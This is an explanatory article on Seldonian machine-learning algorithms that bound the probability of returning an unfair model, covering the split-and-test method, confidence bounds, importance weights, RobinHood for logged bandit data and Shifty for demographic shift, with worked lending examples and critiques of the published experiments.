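# Fairness guarantees from Seldonian algorithms: RobinHood, Shifty and ELF

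## How a Seldonian algorithm guarantees fairness

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine-learning algorithm that lets its user define unacceptable behaviour and set the maximum probability that the algorithm returns a model that behaves that way. Here, the unacceptable behaviour is unfairness in decisions about people, such as who gets a loan.

Suppose a bank uses its past records to learn a rule for approving loans. Each record includes an applicant's sex, other facts about them, and whether they repaid. The bank searches many possible rules for one that, on these records, predicts repayment well and approves men and women at similar rates. But the records are only a sample. A rule that approves men and women equally often among 500 past applicants may approve them at quite different rates among the next 50,000 if the 500 were unrepresentative. Searching makes this worse because, among thousands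 of rules, the one with the smallest gap in approval rates on the records may well have a small gap there only by chance.

More data solves that problem but not a second one. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the second with an invented hiring problem. An employer predicts applicants' aptitude from a single score for their résumé. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, the groups are equally large, and the résumé score is aptitude plus random noise. The best-fitting straight line predicts aptitude as two thirds of the résumé score. Its predictions average 0.67 for group A, a third of a point too low, and −0.67 for group B, a third of a point too high. This gap of 0.67 between the groups' average errors persists with unlimited data, even though the groups are the same size and the line makes no use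 of group membership, because the line is fitted to minimise overall error rather than to spread it evenly between the groups.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that the algorithm minimises, which leaves the user to guess how large the penalty should be. Under the framework in the 2017 preprint, the designer must instead supply an algorithm that keeps the probability of unfairness within a limit, for any definition of unfairness within a broad class. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues presented the full framework in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019). It is named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. According to the paper, the strict laws of robotics in Seldon's universe failed because they did not account for probability. Three algorithms extend the framework to harder fairness problems: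 RobinHood learns fair decision policies from logged data, Shifty addresses fairness when the population changes, and ELF addresses fairness in the later effects of decisions.

### The form of the guarantee

Write θ for the parameters of a model, the numbers that fix what it does. The user supplies a constraint objective g(θ), which measures the model's unfairness over the whole population that the data come from. The model counts as fair when g(θ) ≤ 0. Write D for the training data and a(D) for whatever the algorithm a returns from them. The algorithm is Seldonian if

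Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the highest probability of an unfair model that the user accepts, often 0.05. The user need not know the value of g(θ) for any model at all, only how to estimate it from records.

The standard definitions of fairness give ready-made choices of g. In lending terms:

- Demographic parity: the bank approves the same share of each group.
- Disparate impact: the bank avoids it if the lower of the two groups' approval rates is at least a set fraction of the higher, usually 80%.
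- Equal opportunity: among people who would repay, the bank wrongly refuses the same share of each group.
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity holds, and among people who would not repay, the bank wrongly approves the same share of each group. (The second half on its own has the name predictive equality.)

Requiring exact equality is too strict, so the user sets a tolerance ε. For demographic parity, g(θ) is the absolute difference between the two groups' approval rates, minus ε. With ε = 0.15, a model that approves 60% of men and 50% of women has g(θ) = −0.05 and counts as fair.

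The formula is not specific to fairness. Thomas and colleagues also applied it to insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, where the unacceptable behaviour was an increase in low blood sugar. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), the RobinHood paper, one reviewer objected that the paper overemphasised the word "fair" when its real contribution was to hold a model to chosen statistical properties. The mathematics supports this objection, because the guarantee covers only the property that g measures. If a bank chooses a poor g, the guarantee still holds for that property but may not ensure fairness.

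### Split, choose, test

Seldonian algorithms of this family first split the data into two parts. Candidate selection uses the first part to choose a single model, the candidate θc, with no limit on how long or how greedily it searches. The safety test uses only the second, held-out part to compute an upper bound U on g(θc), by a method that puts U below the true value with probability at most δ. If U ≤ 0, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found (NSF), which counts as fair by definition.

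Suppose the algorithm returns an unfair model θc. Then g(θc) > 0 because the model is unfair, and U ≤ 0 because it passed the test, so the bound U is below the true value g(θc). For any one model fixed in advance, this happens with probability at most δ. The candidate counts as fixed in advance because candidate selection never uses the held-out data. The probability of returning an unfair model is therefore at most δ, no matter how poorly candidate selection performs.

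This argument holds only if the candidate is a single model chosen before the test. If the bank instead tried 20 unfair models on the same held-out data and kept any that passed, each would have up to a 5% chance of passing. If those chances were independent, at least one model would pass up to 64% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that an algorithm that checks every model on the same data can fail with probability as high as δ times the number of models, or 1 if that is smaller. A bank makes the same mistake if it gets NSF, reshuffles the same records into a new split and tries again until something passes.

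The drawback of splitting the data is that records used for the test cannot help find a good model. In their first regression algorithms, Thomas and colleagues used 20% of the data for candidate selection and 80% for the test. Another option is to test many models on all the data and lower δ to account for how many are tested, but the test becomes very hard to pass when there are many models. *SNPL* (2025), a method for choosing policies under several safety constraints, avoids both splitting and the stricter δ by using algorithmic stability, which is roughly a limit on how much any single record can affect the choice of model. In its real-world experiments, it found acceptable policies more often than other approaches with the same guarantees.

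A good candidate must also be likely to pass the safety test. Candidate selection therefore uses its own part of the data to predict the bound that the test will compute, and looks for the best-performing model whose predicted bound is below zero. These predictions tend to be too optimistic. As *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) explains, the search uses the same records repeatedly, so it may overfit to them and overstate the chance of passing. Widening the prediction's margin helps correct this, and the t-test version by Thomas and colleagues doubles it. At worst, a bad prediction makes the algorithm return "No Solution Found" (NSF) more often, because the safety test on held-out data still determines whether a candidate is accepted.

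### Two ways to compute the bound

Everything now hangs on U. Suppose that m held-out cases each give an independent estimate of the quantity to be bounded, with average z̄. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, gives

U = z̄ + (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2m),

where a and b are the lowest and highest values that a single estimate can take. It assumes nothing else about how the estimates are distributed. Student's t-test gives

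U = z̄ + (s / √m) · t,

where s is the standard deviation of the estimates in the sample and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This bound is exact only if the average z̄ follows a normal distribution.

Say the bank wants to limit the false-positive rate to 0.20, meaning the model may approve at most a fifth of the applicants who would default. The constraint objective is then the true false-positive rate minus 0.20. The held-out data contain 400 people who defaulted, and the candidate approves 60 of them, an observed rate of 0.15. The bank has set δ = 0.05.

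Each case counts as 0 or 1, so b − a = 1, and Hoeffding's margin is √(2.996 / 800), or about 0.061. The upper bound on the false-positive rate is 0.211, which exceeds 0.20, so the algorithm returns NSF. For the t-test on the same data and candidate, s is about 0.358 and t about 1.65, so the margin is 0.358 / 20 × 1.65, or about 0.029. The upper bound is 0.179, which is below 0.20, so the algorithm returns the model. With an observed rate of 0.15, the algorithm would need about 600 relevant cases to return the model using Hoeffding's bound.

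The gap can be far wider than that. Thomas and colleagues ran both versions on the invented hiring problem, with δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.1 on the difference between the groups' average errors. The t-test version needed around 10,000 training records to return a model in more than half of the trials, while the Hoeffding version needed around 300,000. In 200 trials at each size, the Hoeffding version never returned a model that broke the constraint, which is a sign of how cautious it is.

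The t-test needs less data because it treats the sample average as normally distributed. This approximation is close with 400 independent cases but can be poor with only a few. Suppose the held-out data contain only ten defaulters and a model's true false-positive rate is 0.21, just over the limit. The model approves none of the ten with probability 0.79 to the tenth power, or about 9.5%. The sample average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the t bound is also zero and the unfair model passes. That 9.5% chance is higher than the 5% maximum the bank set.

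Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee rests on a "reasonable but false" assumption of this kind. They warn against calling such an algorithm Seldonian by declaring that it applies only where the averages are normal, when in real problems they are only approximately normal. Later work by some of the same researchers is slightly at odds with that advice. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, the ELF paper, assume normality in their fairness theorem and call algorithms that satisfy the guarantee Seldonian. The theorem is correct, but by the 2019 standard the t-test version of ELF is quasi-Seldonian.

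Early experiments suggest that the approximation does little harm in practice. The *Science* paper used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict from entrance exams whether a student's grade average would reach 3.0. It tested each of five definitions of fairness separately, with 250 trials at each dataset size. The failure rate (the share of trials in which an algorithm returns a model that breaks the constraint) stayed below 5% for both the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers. Two established fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one of the five definitions. The comparison is partly unfair because neither was built for all five, but on small datasets they often violated even the definitions they were built for. The Seldonian classifiers were sometimes less accurate, and they often returned NSF when data were scarce.

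### What δ counts

The probability in the guarantee is over datasets, so δ = 0.05 does not mean that a returned model is fair with probability 95%. Suppose the bank could equally well have collected any of 1,000 datasets, and the algorithm returns NSF on 900 of them, a fair model on 50 and an unfair model on 50. It returns an unfair model on 5% of the datasets, which satisfies δ = 0.05, even though half of the models it returns are unfair.

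In the extreme case, no model can meet the user's constraints. In the hiring problem, for example, no line keeps both the groups' average predictions and their average errors close together. If a user demands both, the algorithm should nearly always return NSF, but any model it does return is certain to be unfair. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of trials that returned a model. Each constraint also has its own δ, so with two constraints at δ = 0.05 each, the chance of returning a model that breaks at least one can reach 10%.

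Returning "No Solution Found" (NSF) counts as fair because the algorithm then changes nothing. This makes sense for a bank that can keep using its existing lending rule, but less sense when someone needs a new decision rule immediately. The existing rule may also be unfair, and the guarantee does not cover it.

An algorithm that always returned NSF would satisfy the guarantee but be useless. Researchers rule this out by proving that the algorithm is also consistent, meaning that if a fair solution exists, the probability that the algorithm returns one tends to 1 as the amount of data grows. The proofs need some technical conditions, including that at least one model lies inside the fair region and not on its edge. Because consistency only describes the limit, a bank with 5,000 records can't use it to work out how much data it needs or how likely it is to get a model. It would need to look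 at experiments like the hiring one, where changing only the bound changed the amount of data needed thirtyfold.

### Learning from another rule's decisions

In the false-positive example, the bank could count the new model's mistakes by running it on old records, because those records already showed who defaulted. But many quantities, such as applicants' savings two years later, depend on the decision itself. The bank's records show only what happened after decisions made by the old rule, known as the behaviour policy, and the new rule would have decided some of those cases differently.

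Importance weights solve this problem. The algorithm multiplies each recorded outcome by the probability that the new rule would take the recorded decision, divided by the probability that the old rule took it. Suppose the old rule approves an applicant with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.8. Approved cases then get a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and refused cases get 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If the outcome is 10 after an approval and 5 after a refusal, the unweighted average under the old rule is 7.5. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 9, which matches the new rule's average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. The algorithm can use the weighted outcomes directly in either bound.

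The method works only if the old rule had some chance of making every decision the new rule might make. If the bank had never approved applicants without a credit history, its records would not show how loans affect them, and no weight could make up for the missing data. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls this condition "full support" and describes it as a key theoretical requirement of the weighting. A rule that decides partly at random meets this requirement, unlike a fixed cut-off score.

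The theory still holds if the old rule had only a small chance of making a given decision, but the test then needs more data. If outcomes lie between 0 and 10, the weighted outcomes in the example lie between 0 and 16. Had the old rule approved only 5% of the time, an approval would carry a weight of 16 and the range would run to 160. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range, so a range ten times as wide needs a hundred times as many cases for the same precision. Weber, Metevier and colleagues, in *Beyond Prediction* (2025), treat this as a safeguard of sorts, because a candidate that departs too far from the old rule gets large weights and a wide interval, and so tends to fail the test. However, this also makes it hardest for a new rule to pass where the old one most needs changing.

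## RobinHood: fair decision policies from logged data

When a bank refuses an applicant, it never finds out whether that person would have repaid. RobinHood learns a new lending rule from these incomplete records and limits the probability that the rule is unfair. Blossom Metevier and colleagues presented it in 2019 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. One reviewer believed it was the first algorithm to enforce user-defined fairness constraints in this setting, which researchers call the offline contextual bandit.

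### Learning from one outcome per person

Each record in an offline contextual bandit contains a context (what the bank knew about the applicant), an action (approve or refuse), and a reward (a number measuring the outcome, such as the money gained or lost). The algorithm learns a policy, which gives each action a probability in each context, to maximize expected reward. "Bandit" refers to slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler sees only the payout of the machine he plays. "Offline" means that the algorithm learns from a fixed set of old records.

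RobinHood has to estimate a new policy's reward with importance weights because each bandit record contains the reward of only the action taken. Classification is easier because every training record includes the correct label, so a spam filter's designer can check any model against any stored email.

Online bandit algorithms learn by experiment, which does little harm when they are choosing advertisements. A bank that learned this way would lend to some people just to see whether they default and refuse others who would have repaid, and it might treat one group worse than another while it learned. RobinHood learns from logged data instead, so it makes no live decisions during training.

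### Writing a definition of fairness

The user builds the constraint objective g from base variables, which are quantities that the algorithm can bound from data, such as a group's approval rate, false-positive rate or expected reward. The user may add, subtract, multiply and divide them, and take absolute values and maxima. *Advanced Topics*, a University of Massachusetts guide to the framework, describes the resulting expression as a tree. The algorithm computes a confidence interval for each base variable and passes the intervals up through the operations until it has an interval for g.

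For example, demographic parity with δ = 0.05 has two base variables, the approval rates of men and women, so each interval may miss its true value with probability at most 0.025. Both intervals are then correct with probability at least 95%. If the intervals are [0.60, 0.68] for men and [0.55, 0.65] for women, the difference lies between 0.60 − 0.65 = −0.05 and 0.68 − 0.55 = 0.13. Its absolute value lies in [0, 0.13], because the true difference could be zero. The upper bound on g is 0.13 minus the tolerance, so the policy fails with a tolerance of 0.10, where the bound is 0.03, and passes with a tolerance of 0.15, where it is −0.02.

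This policy's observed gap, the difference between the midpoints, is 0.04. The rest of the 0.13 is margin. Adding the two margins in full is cautious, since both estimates are unlikely to be that wrong in opposite directions at once. Under Hoeffding's inequality, intervals this narrow require about 1,150 men and 740 women in the held-out data. Division can be worse, because if the interval for a denominator contains zero, the algorithm gets no usable bound and the policy can't pass.

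Some useful definitions need a base variable that is hard to estimate. Metevier and colleagues imagine a policy that chooses which personal finance course each person takes. Average income in 2015 was $75,847 in Maryland and $40,593 in Mississippi, and no course could close that gap, so requiring equal incomes would be pointless. The user could instead require each state's average income to be within $500 of the highest average that any available policy could achieve there.

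Nobody knows which policy achieves that best average, so RobinHood computes an upper bound for every policy and takes the largest. The largest bound can be below the best achievable average only if every policy's bound is. That includes the best policy's bound, which is too low with probability at most δ. The chance of error with n policies is therefore at most δ, rather than nδ.

Users who can write their own fairness definitions can also write wrong ones. Metevier and colleagues' formula for equalized odds compares women's false-positive rate with men's true-positive rate (the share of people who would repay that the bank approves), and men's false-positive rate with women's true-positive rate. A perfect policy, which approves everyone who would repay and nobody else, scores 2 − ε on this formula and so counts as unfair. Another policy might approve 80% of the women who would repay and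 20% of those who would not, but 20% of the men who would repay and 80% of those who would not. It would score −ε and count as fair. The formula should have compared women's false-positive rate with men's, and women's true-positive rate with men's, and no safety test would catch the mistake.

### Searching for a candidate

Candidate selection scores each policy. If the policy's predicted bounds are all at or below zero, its score is its estimated reward. Otherwise, its score is the lowest estimated reward of any policy, minus the total amount by which its predicted bounds exceed zero. A policy predicted to fail therefore never outranks one predicted to pass, and among policies predicted to fail, the search moves towards the smallest violation.

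RobinHood computes each predicted margin using the number of records in the safety test, then doubles the margin to offset overly optimistic predictions during the search.

Doubling the margins can make the search ignore reward. In the lending example, the margins of 0.04 and 0.05 become 0.08 and 0.10, so even a policy with no observed gap gets a predicted bound of 0.18 on the gap. If the tolerance is 0.15 and the margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives every policy the same margins, RobinHood predicts that every policy will fail the safety test. The search then picks a candidate for its small gap, regardless of reward. RobinHood still sends this candidate to the safety test, and it may well pass.

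The experiments used the search method CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It randomly samples parameter settings from a distribution, scores them, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. It doesn't require derivatives, which helps when the score jumps from a reward to a penalty. A user can substitute another search method.

RobinHood is also consistent, and the proof of this makes five assumptions:

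- The scores change smoothly as the policy's parameters change, apart from jumps between a countable number of regions.
- g is a continuous function of the base variables, which holds for division if the denominators are positive.
- At least one policy is fair with some room to spare.
- The estimated reward of every policy converges to its true reward. This fails if the behaviour policy never took some action that the new policy needs.
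- The confidence intervals close in on the true values.

A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the third assumption is very strong. A user can rarely know in advance that it holds. The fairness guarantee doesn't depend on it, though, because NSF is the correct output when no fair policy exists. The proof also assumes that the search finds the highest-scoring policy, which CMA-ES does not guarantee.

### Three experiments

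Metevier and colleagues set δ at 5% and compared RobinHood with three algorithms that always return a policy. POEM and Offset Tree learn from logged decisions without any fairness constraint. NaïveFairBandit, which the researchers built for the comparison, uses the same constraints as RobinHood but omits the doubled margins and the safety test.

In the tutoring experiment, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, learned an invented operation and then answered ten questions. To compute A$B, they had to round A/10 up to a whole number and multiply it by B, so 16$4 is 8. One tutorial explained the operation with code and examples, and another gave a convoluted explanation with fewer examples. These two tutorials gave 1,988 samples. A third, which gave men a clear definition and women a false one, brought the total to 2,581. The constraints compared each group's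 expected score under the new policy with that group's average score in the data.

With the third tutorial included, the researchers reweighted the samples to imitate a population of 80% men and 20% women. This imbalance can give a harmful tutorial the highest average score. Suppose men get 9 answers right after that tutorial and women get 1, while everyone gets 7 right after the clear tutorial. The harmful tutorial averages 7.4, so it is the better choice for maximizing the average unless the policy can choose by gender. The algorithms without fairness constraints kept failing in this experiment however much data they had. RobinHood used bootstrap intervals here, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, so this version was quasi-Seldonian.

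The loan experiment used the Statlog German credit data on 1,000 people. Metevier and colleagues set aside 600 records for evaluation and trained on up to 400, using 160 of those for candidate selection and 240 for the safety test. Under demographic parity, RobinHood's reward approached that of Offset Tree and NaïveFairBandit as the training set grew. The other algorithms soon returned fair policies too, so profit and fairness hardly conflicted on these data. The tolerance of 0.23 was also loose, since it would let a bank approve 73% of men and 50% of women.

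A test of disparate impact used the same data, but the printed constraint can't be right. It requires both the ratio of the two approval rates and its inverse to stay below a limit smaller than 1. No policy can do this, because if one of them is below 1, the other is above it. The intended rule was probably that the smaller of the two must be at least 0.8, since a minus sign missing from the formula would explain why the printed tolerance is negative (ε = −0.8). The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial D*, a guide to later software for building such algorithms, writes disparate impact in this form for the same German data, and the software's default threshold is 0.8.

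In a disparate-impact comparison with online fairness methods, RobinHood had an acceptable failure rate of 5%. Metevier and colleagues ran 50 trials, which is few for a claim about a 5% rate. An algorithm with a true failure rate of 10% would fail at most twice in 50 trials about 11% of the time. The data are also a weak point. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset, the Statlog original has "severe errors in the coding information". In the experiments, they took each applicant's sex from a code that also covers marital status, so an error in that code would put applicants in the wrong group.

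In the last experiment, Metevier and colleagues used criminal recidivism records released by the news organisation ProPublica and limited how much decision rates could differ between racial groups. They again reported that RobinHood found fair policies with competitive performance.

NaïveFairBandit is the most informative baseline because comparing it with RobinHood isolates the effect of the safety test. It searches for policies whose upper bounds are below zero, but selecting a policy for its low bound invalidates the bound's confidence guarantee. In the loan experiment, the baselines' policies became fair only with more data than the smallest training sets provided. The safety test matters most at those small sizes, because RobinHood can return NSF while NaïveFairBandit has to return a policy.

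### What the reviewers questioned

The NeurIPS reviewers clearly agreed in favour of the paper but questioned several points. Metevier and colleagues accepted the criticism of the word "fair" and made the user responsible for choosing a definition that captures fairness.

Another objection was that some fairness definitions conflict. Suppose 80% of men and 60% of women applying for a loan would repay it. Under equalized odds, a bank must approve the same share t of those who would repay in each group, and the same share f of those who would not. The approval rates are then 0.8t + 0.2f for men and 0.6t + 0.4f for women, a gap of 0.2(t − f). To keep this gap within 0.05, the bank must keep t − f to at most 0.25, for example by approving 60% of good applicants and 35% of bad ones. Equal approval rates for men and women would require the bank to approve good and bad applicants at the same rate,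 so the policy could not distinguish between them.

When constraints conflict, RobinHood returns "No Solution Found" (NSF). This is safe, but it leaves the user unsure whether the constraints are impossible to satisfy or there is too little data. The Seldonian Toolkit guide lists both as possible causes of persistent NSF results, and suggests running the algorithm repeatedly on different amounts of data to help find out which applies.

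One NeurIPS reviewer asked why RobinHood returns "No Solution Found" (NSF) instead of a uniformly random policy, which would treat everyone alike. Metevier and colleagues left that choice to the user, which seems right because a random policy can still be unfair or perform badly. In the tutoring study, choosing among the three tutorials at random would misinform a third of the women and none of the men. Lending at random would equalize a bank's approval rates across groups but cause heavy losses.

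No theoretical result yet shows how much data RobinHood needs. A reviewer took the experiments as evidence that it needs a similar amount to other methods, but those experiments had few base variables and mostly mild constraints.

### Faster search, weaker guarantee

Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, argue that black-box search makes RobinHood hard to use on large problems. One of their datasets has 320,120 prescription reminders, 1,578 facts about each patient and 12 possible sending times. A linear policy would have about 19,000 parameters, and standard CMA-ES, a black-box search method, would have to maintain a matrix with about 360 million entries.

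An alternative, GC-PG, follows the gradient of the expected reward and adds a penalty that grows while the gap in reward between groups exceeds the tolerance and shrinks otherwise. In effect, this gives more weight to the group doing worse. GC-PG estimates rewards with a model and uses importance weights to correct the model's errors. In the old reminder data, 73% of women and 69% of men picked up their prescriptions. A policy trained only for reward raised these rates to 80% and 73%, widening the gap, while GC-PG reached 79% and 75%.

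Guo and colleagues also found RobinHood too conservative. On data about drug use, with four possible actions and a tolerance of 0.03 between education groups, it earned an average reward of 0.137, against 0.521 for GC-PG. Random choice would earn about 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.05, RobinHood's reward rose to 0.501. The scoring rule probably explains the low reward. If every policy seems bound to fail, the search minimises only the gap between groups, and a policy that is nearly always wrong for everyone has a small gap.

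However, the comparison may not have included the safety test. On income data with a tolerance of 0.07, RobinHood's gap averaged 0.095 over 30 runs, with little variation. A working test with δ = 0.05 should rarely allow such a result, and Guo and colleagues describe only RobinHood's scoring rule. GC-PG also exceeded its tolerance on the same data, with average gaps between racial groups of 0.049 to 0.066 when the tolerance was 0.03. GC-PG's theorem shows that the search approaches a point where small changes bring no further improvement, up to an error that shrinks with more data, but it doesn't limit the probability of returning an unfair policy.

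A user can use both. The Seldonian Toolkit uses gradient descent with similar penalties for candidate selection and then applies the usual safety test, though its guide covers only classification.

### Fair policies and unfair runs

A fair policy can still produce an unfair set of decisions. Suppose a bank approves each applicant with probability 0.5, and the next 100 applicants are 50 men and 50 women. The two approval rates will differ by more than ten percentage points about 27% of the time. RobinHood's guarantee covers the policy's long-run rates, so it does not limit the gap in a single batch of decisions, which is all a regulator would see in a quarterly audit.

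*Fairness Shields*, a 2025 conference paper by Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, addresses this with a program that sits between a model and its final decisions. The shield receives each person's group, the model's recommendation and a penalty for overruling it. It works backwards from the end of the run to find the interventions with the lowest total penalty that keep the observed gap within the limit. The researchers tested classifiers from five training methods, four of them designed for fairness, in runs of 100 decisions for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity. Without a shield, 44% of cases broke the limit for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity. The shield prevented all of these violations, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

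The drawback is that a person's result can depend on who came before. In an example from Cano and colleagues, an employer with two candidates left has accepted 12 of 24 from one language group and 17 of 24 from the other. If it accepts another from the second group, the shield must reject the last candidate if they belong to that group, or accept them if they belong to the first, whatever their merits.

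RobinHood's proof assumes that future applicants are drawn independently from the same population as the old records, so it doesn't cover changes in the mix of applicants. A NeurIPS reviewer asked how the guarantee might extend beyond that assumption. A shield, by contrast, keeps its guarantee even if the mix differs from what its designers expected, as long as no new kind of case appears.

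## Shifty: fairness when the population changes

RobinHood's guarantee can stop holding when the population changes, even if the policy and everyone's behaviour stay the same. Suppose a bank requires its model to wrongly refuse at most 20% of the women who would repay. The model wrongly refuses 10% of these women in the city and 40% in the countryside. If 80% of them live in the city, the overall rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, which is within the limit. If the bank opens rural branches and the split becomes 50/50, the same model's rate rises to 25% and breaks the constraint. A safety test on the old records could not have revealed this.

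Shifty extends the Seldonian guarantee to this kind of change. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues designed it for classifiers and for cases where the bank has no data from the new population (*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, 2022). The bank only has to describe how the groups' shares of the population may change.

### Which changes Shifty covers

The user names two attributes. The protected attribute, here sex, is the one that the fairness constraint concerns. The shifting attribute, here region, defines the groups whose shares may change. Giguere and colleagues then make two assumptions, which together define a demographic shift:

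- At least one region's share of the population differs between training and use.
- Within each region, the joint distribution of features, labels and the protected attribute stays the same.

The first assumption is only that a shift happens. The proof depends on the second, which is that rural applicants after the shift resemble those before it in income, repayment and the proportion who are women. New branches might well attract a different kind of rural customer, which would violate this assumption.

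The attribute that shifts can also be the one that defines the groups being compared, but for some definitions of fairness this makes Shifty unnecessary. Demographic parity, for example, compares the approval rates of men and women, and neither rate changes if only the share of women does. The gap between the rates can change when a different attribute shifts. If a bank approves 60% of men everywhere, 60% of urban women and 30% of rural women, the gap is 3 percentage points when a tenth of the women are rural and 15 points when half are.

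Most earlier work on fairness in changing populations dealt with covariate shift, where the mix of features changes but the probability of each label given the features does not. For example, a bank's applicants might get younger while a 25-year-old with a given income remains as likely to repay as before. Demographic shift allows that probability to change. If rural applicants repay more often than urban ones with the same income, and region is not among the features, a growing rural share raises the repayment rate at every income. Demographic shift is a form of covariate shift only if the label does not depend on region once the features and the protected attribute are known. Many methods for covariate shift need samples from the new population, but Shifty does not.

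### Weights for a known shift

If the bank knows the new shares, Shifty can correct the old records with importance weights. Write H for the outcome that the constraint limits (1 for a wrong refusal, 0 otherwise), ξ for the event that a case counts towards the constraint (the applicant is a woman who would repay), and T for the region. The rate after the shift is the sum, over regions t, of

E[H | ξ, T = t] × (new share of t among cases that count).

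The first factor is the same before and after the shift, by the second assumption. Multiplying and dividing each term by the old share turns the sum into an average over the old population, E[φ(T)H | ξ], with the weight

φ(t) = (new share of t among cases that count) / (old share of t among cases that count).

If women who would repay are equally common among urban and rural applicants, these shares equal the population shares. The weights are then 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for urban records and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for rural records. The weighted average of the old records is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.40 = 0.25, which is the true rate after the shift.

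Usually the event is more common in one group than in another, and the user knows only the new population shares, written qₜ. Bayes' theorem converts them:

φ(t) = Pr(ξ | T = t) qₜ / (Pr(T = t | ξ) × Σₛ Pr(ξ | T = s) qₛ),

where the sum runs over all the regions s. Suppose women who would repay make up 30% of urban applicants but only 15% of rural ones. When the population goes from 80/20 to 50/50, the rural share of the cases that count goes from a ninth to a third. The weights are 0.75 and 3, and the rate after the shift is exactly 0.20, which just meets the limit. Using the population shares alone would have given 0.25 and rejected a fair model.

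Shifty computes the usual bound from the weighted outcomes on held-out data. The weights must be finite, so every group that will exist after the shift has to appear in the old population. The printed theorem assumes only that each group's probability is at least zero, which is always true, but the proof divides by these probabilities, so they must be positive.

### When the new shares are uncertain

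A bank planning rural branches can rarely predict exactly what share of its applicants will be rural, so Shifty also accepts an interval for each group's share. The safety test finds the largest upper bound across all combinations of shares that the intervals allow, and returns the model only if that bound is at or below zero.

This worst case needs no stricter δ, even though the test considers infinitely many populations. If the true shares lie within the intervals, the largest bound is at least as large as the bound for those shares, so it can be too low only if that bound is also too low. The same reasoning applies to RobinHood's bound on the best achievable average.

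Wide intervals make the test harder to pass, though. In the example where the event is equally common in both regions, a rural share of q gives a rate of 0.10 + 0.30q. The rate stays within 0.20 only if q is at most one third, so no amount of data would let this model pass with an interval that reaches 40%. Sampling error lowers the limit further. With 1,000 held-out cases that count, observed rates equal to the true ones and δ = 0.05, the model passes under the t bound only up to a rural share of about 26%. Covering shares up to 30% would take about 5,550 such cases.

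Candidate selection targets the same worst case by adding a penalty for predicted unfairness to the model's estimated error. Giguere and colleagues describe this error as the largest over the intervals, but their printed formula takes the smallest. This slip could make the model less accurate but not less fair.

For fairness definitions that combine several rates, Shifty uses RobinHood's method of computing an interval for each rate and combining the intervals using the definition's formula. The resulting bounds can be especially conservative when the population changes, because the method doesn't account for how a shift may move several of these rates together.

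### Experiments with simulated shifts

Giguere and colleagues tested the t-test version on two datasets, with δ = 0.05 and over 25 trials. The first was the Adult census data on 48,842 people, from which they kept the black and white individuals and predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Race was the protected attribute, and sex was the attribute whose distribution shifted. The second was the 43,303 Brazilian student records from the 2019 *Science* paper, with the roles of race and sex reversed.

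The researchers simulated the shifts by resampling. They drew training sets from the full dataset, then evaluated each model on the same people with the groups reweighted. This let them repeat an identical shift many times and calculate each model's unfairness exactly. Because the simulation satisfied the assumptions, any excess failures would come from the algorithm itself. For uncertain shifts, they searched the allowed group shares for the mix that made each model most unfair.

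The known shifts differed greatly in size. In the census data, the smaller sex group fell from 32.4% to 15% of the population. In the student data, one racial group grew from 0.6% to 30%, so each of its members got a weight of around 50.

Shifty's failure rate never exceeded 5% in the experiments with known shifts. It was compared with ordinary Seldonian algorithms, Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn, a 2021 method for covariate shift that offers no guarantee. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms guarantee fairness only for the population before the shift, and their models sometimes broke the constraints after it. Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn did so frequently, with exceptions. Fairlearn stayed fair on the census data under the constraint labelled equal opportunity, which here compares false-positive rates because the printed formulas swap the usual meanings of equal opportunity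 and predictive equality. On the student data, Fairlearn and RFLearn often had failure rates close to 5%, but frequently exceeded it after the shift.

On the census data, Shifty was about as accurate as the best of the other methods and usually returned a model. On the student data, it tended to return NSF under equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive equality. Giguere and colleagues attribute this to the strict tolerances of 0.05 to 0.10. The weights of 50 probably contributed, since they widen the margins. Every comparison method had a failure rate above 5% in these cases, so NSF was a reasonable answer.

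These experiments had half as many trials as RobinHood's disparate-impact comparison, so they are even weaker evidence of a 5% failure rate. If the true rate were 10%, 25 trials would produce at most one failure about 27% of the time.

Two groups repeated the work in 2023. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (*[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, 2023) reran the original code with small changes, which took 80 hours. Their results supported the fairness guarantee for both known and uncertain shifts, but they could not verify that Shifty loses no accuracy when it has enough data. This was partly because the original comparison used different classifiers and search methods for Shifty and its rivals, so a difference in accuracy might not come from the fairness test. They also found that some settings in the code differed from those in the paper. They accepted that Shifty can work with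 any type of model in theory, but noted that the code supports only CMA-ES, the search method from the RobinHood experiments, which needs more time and larger datasets than methods that use derivatives.

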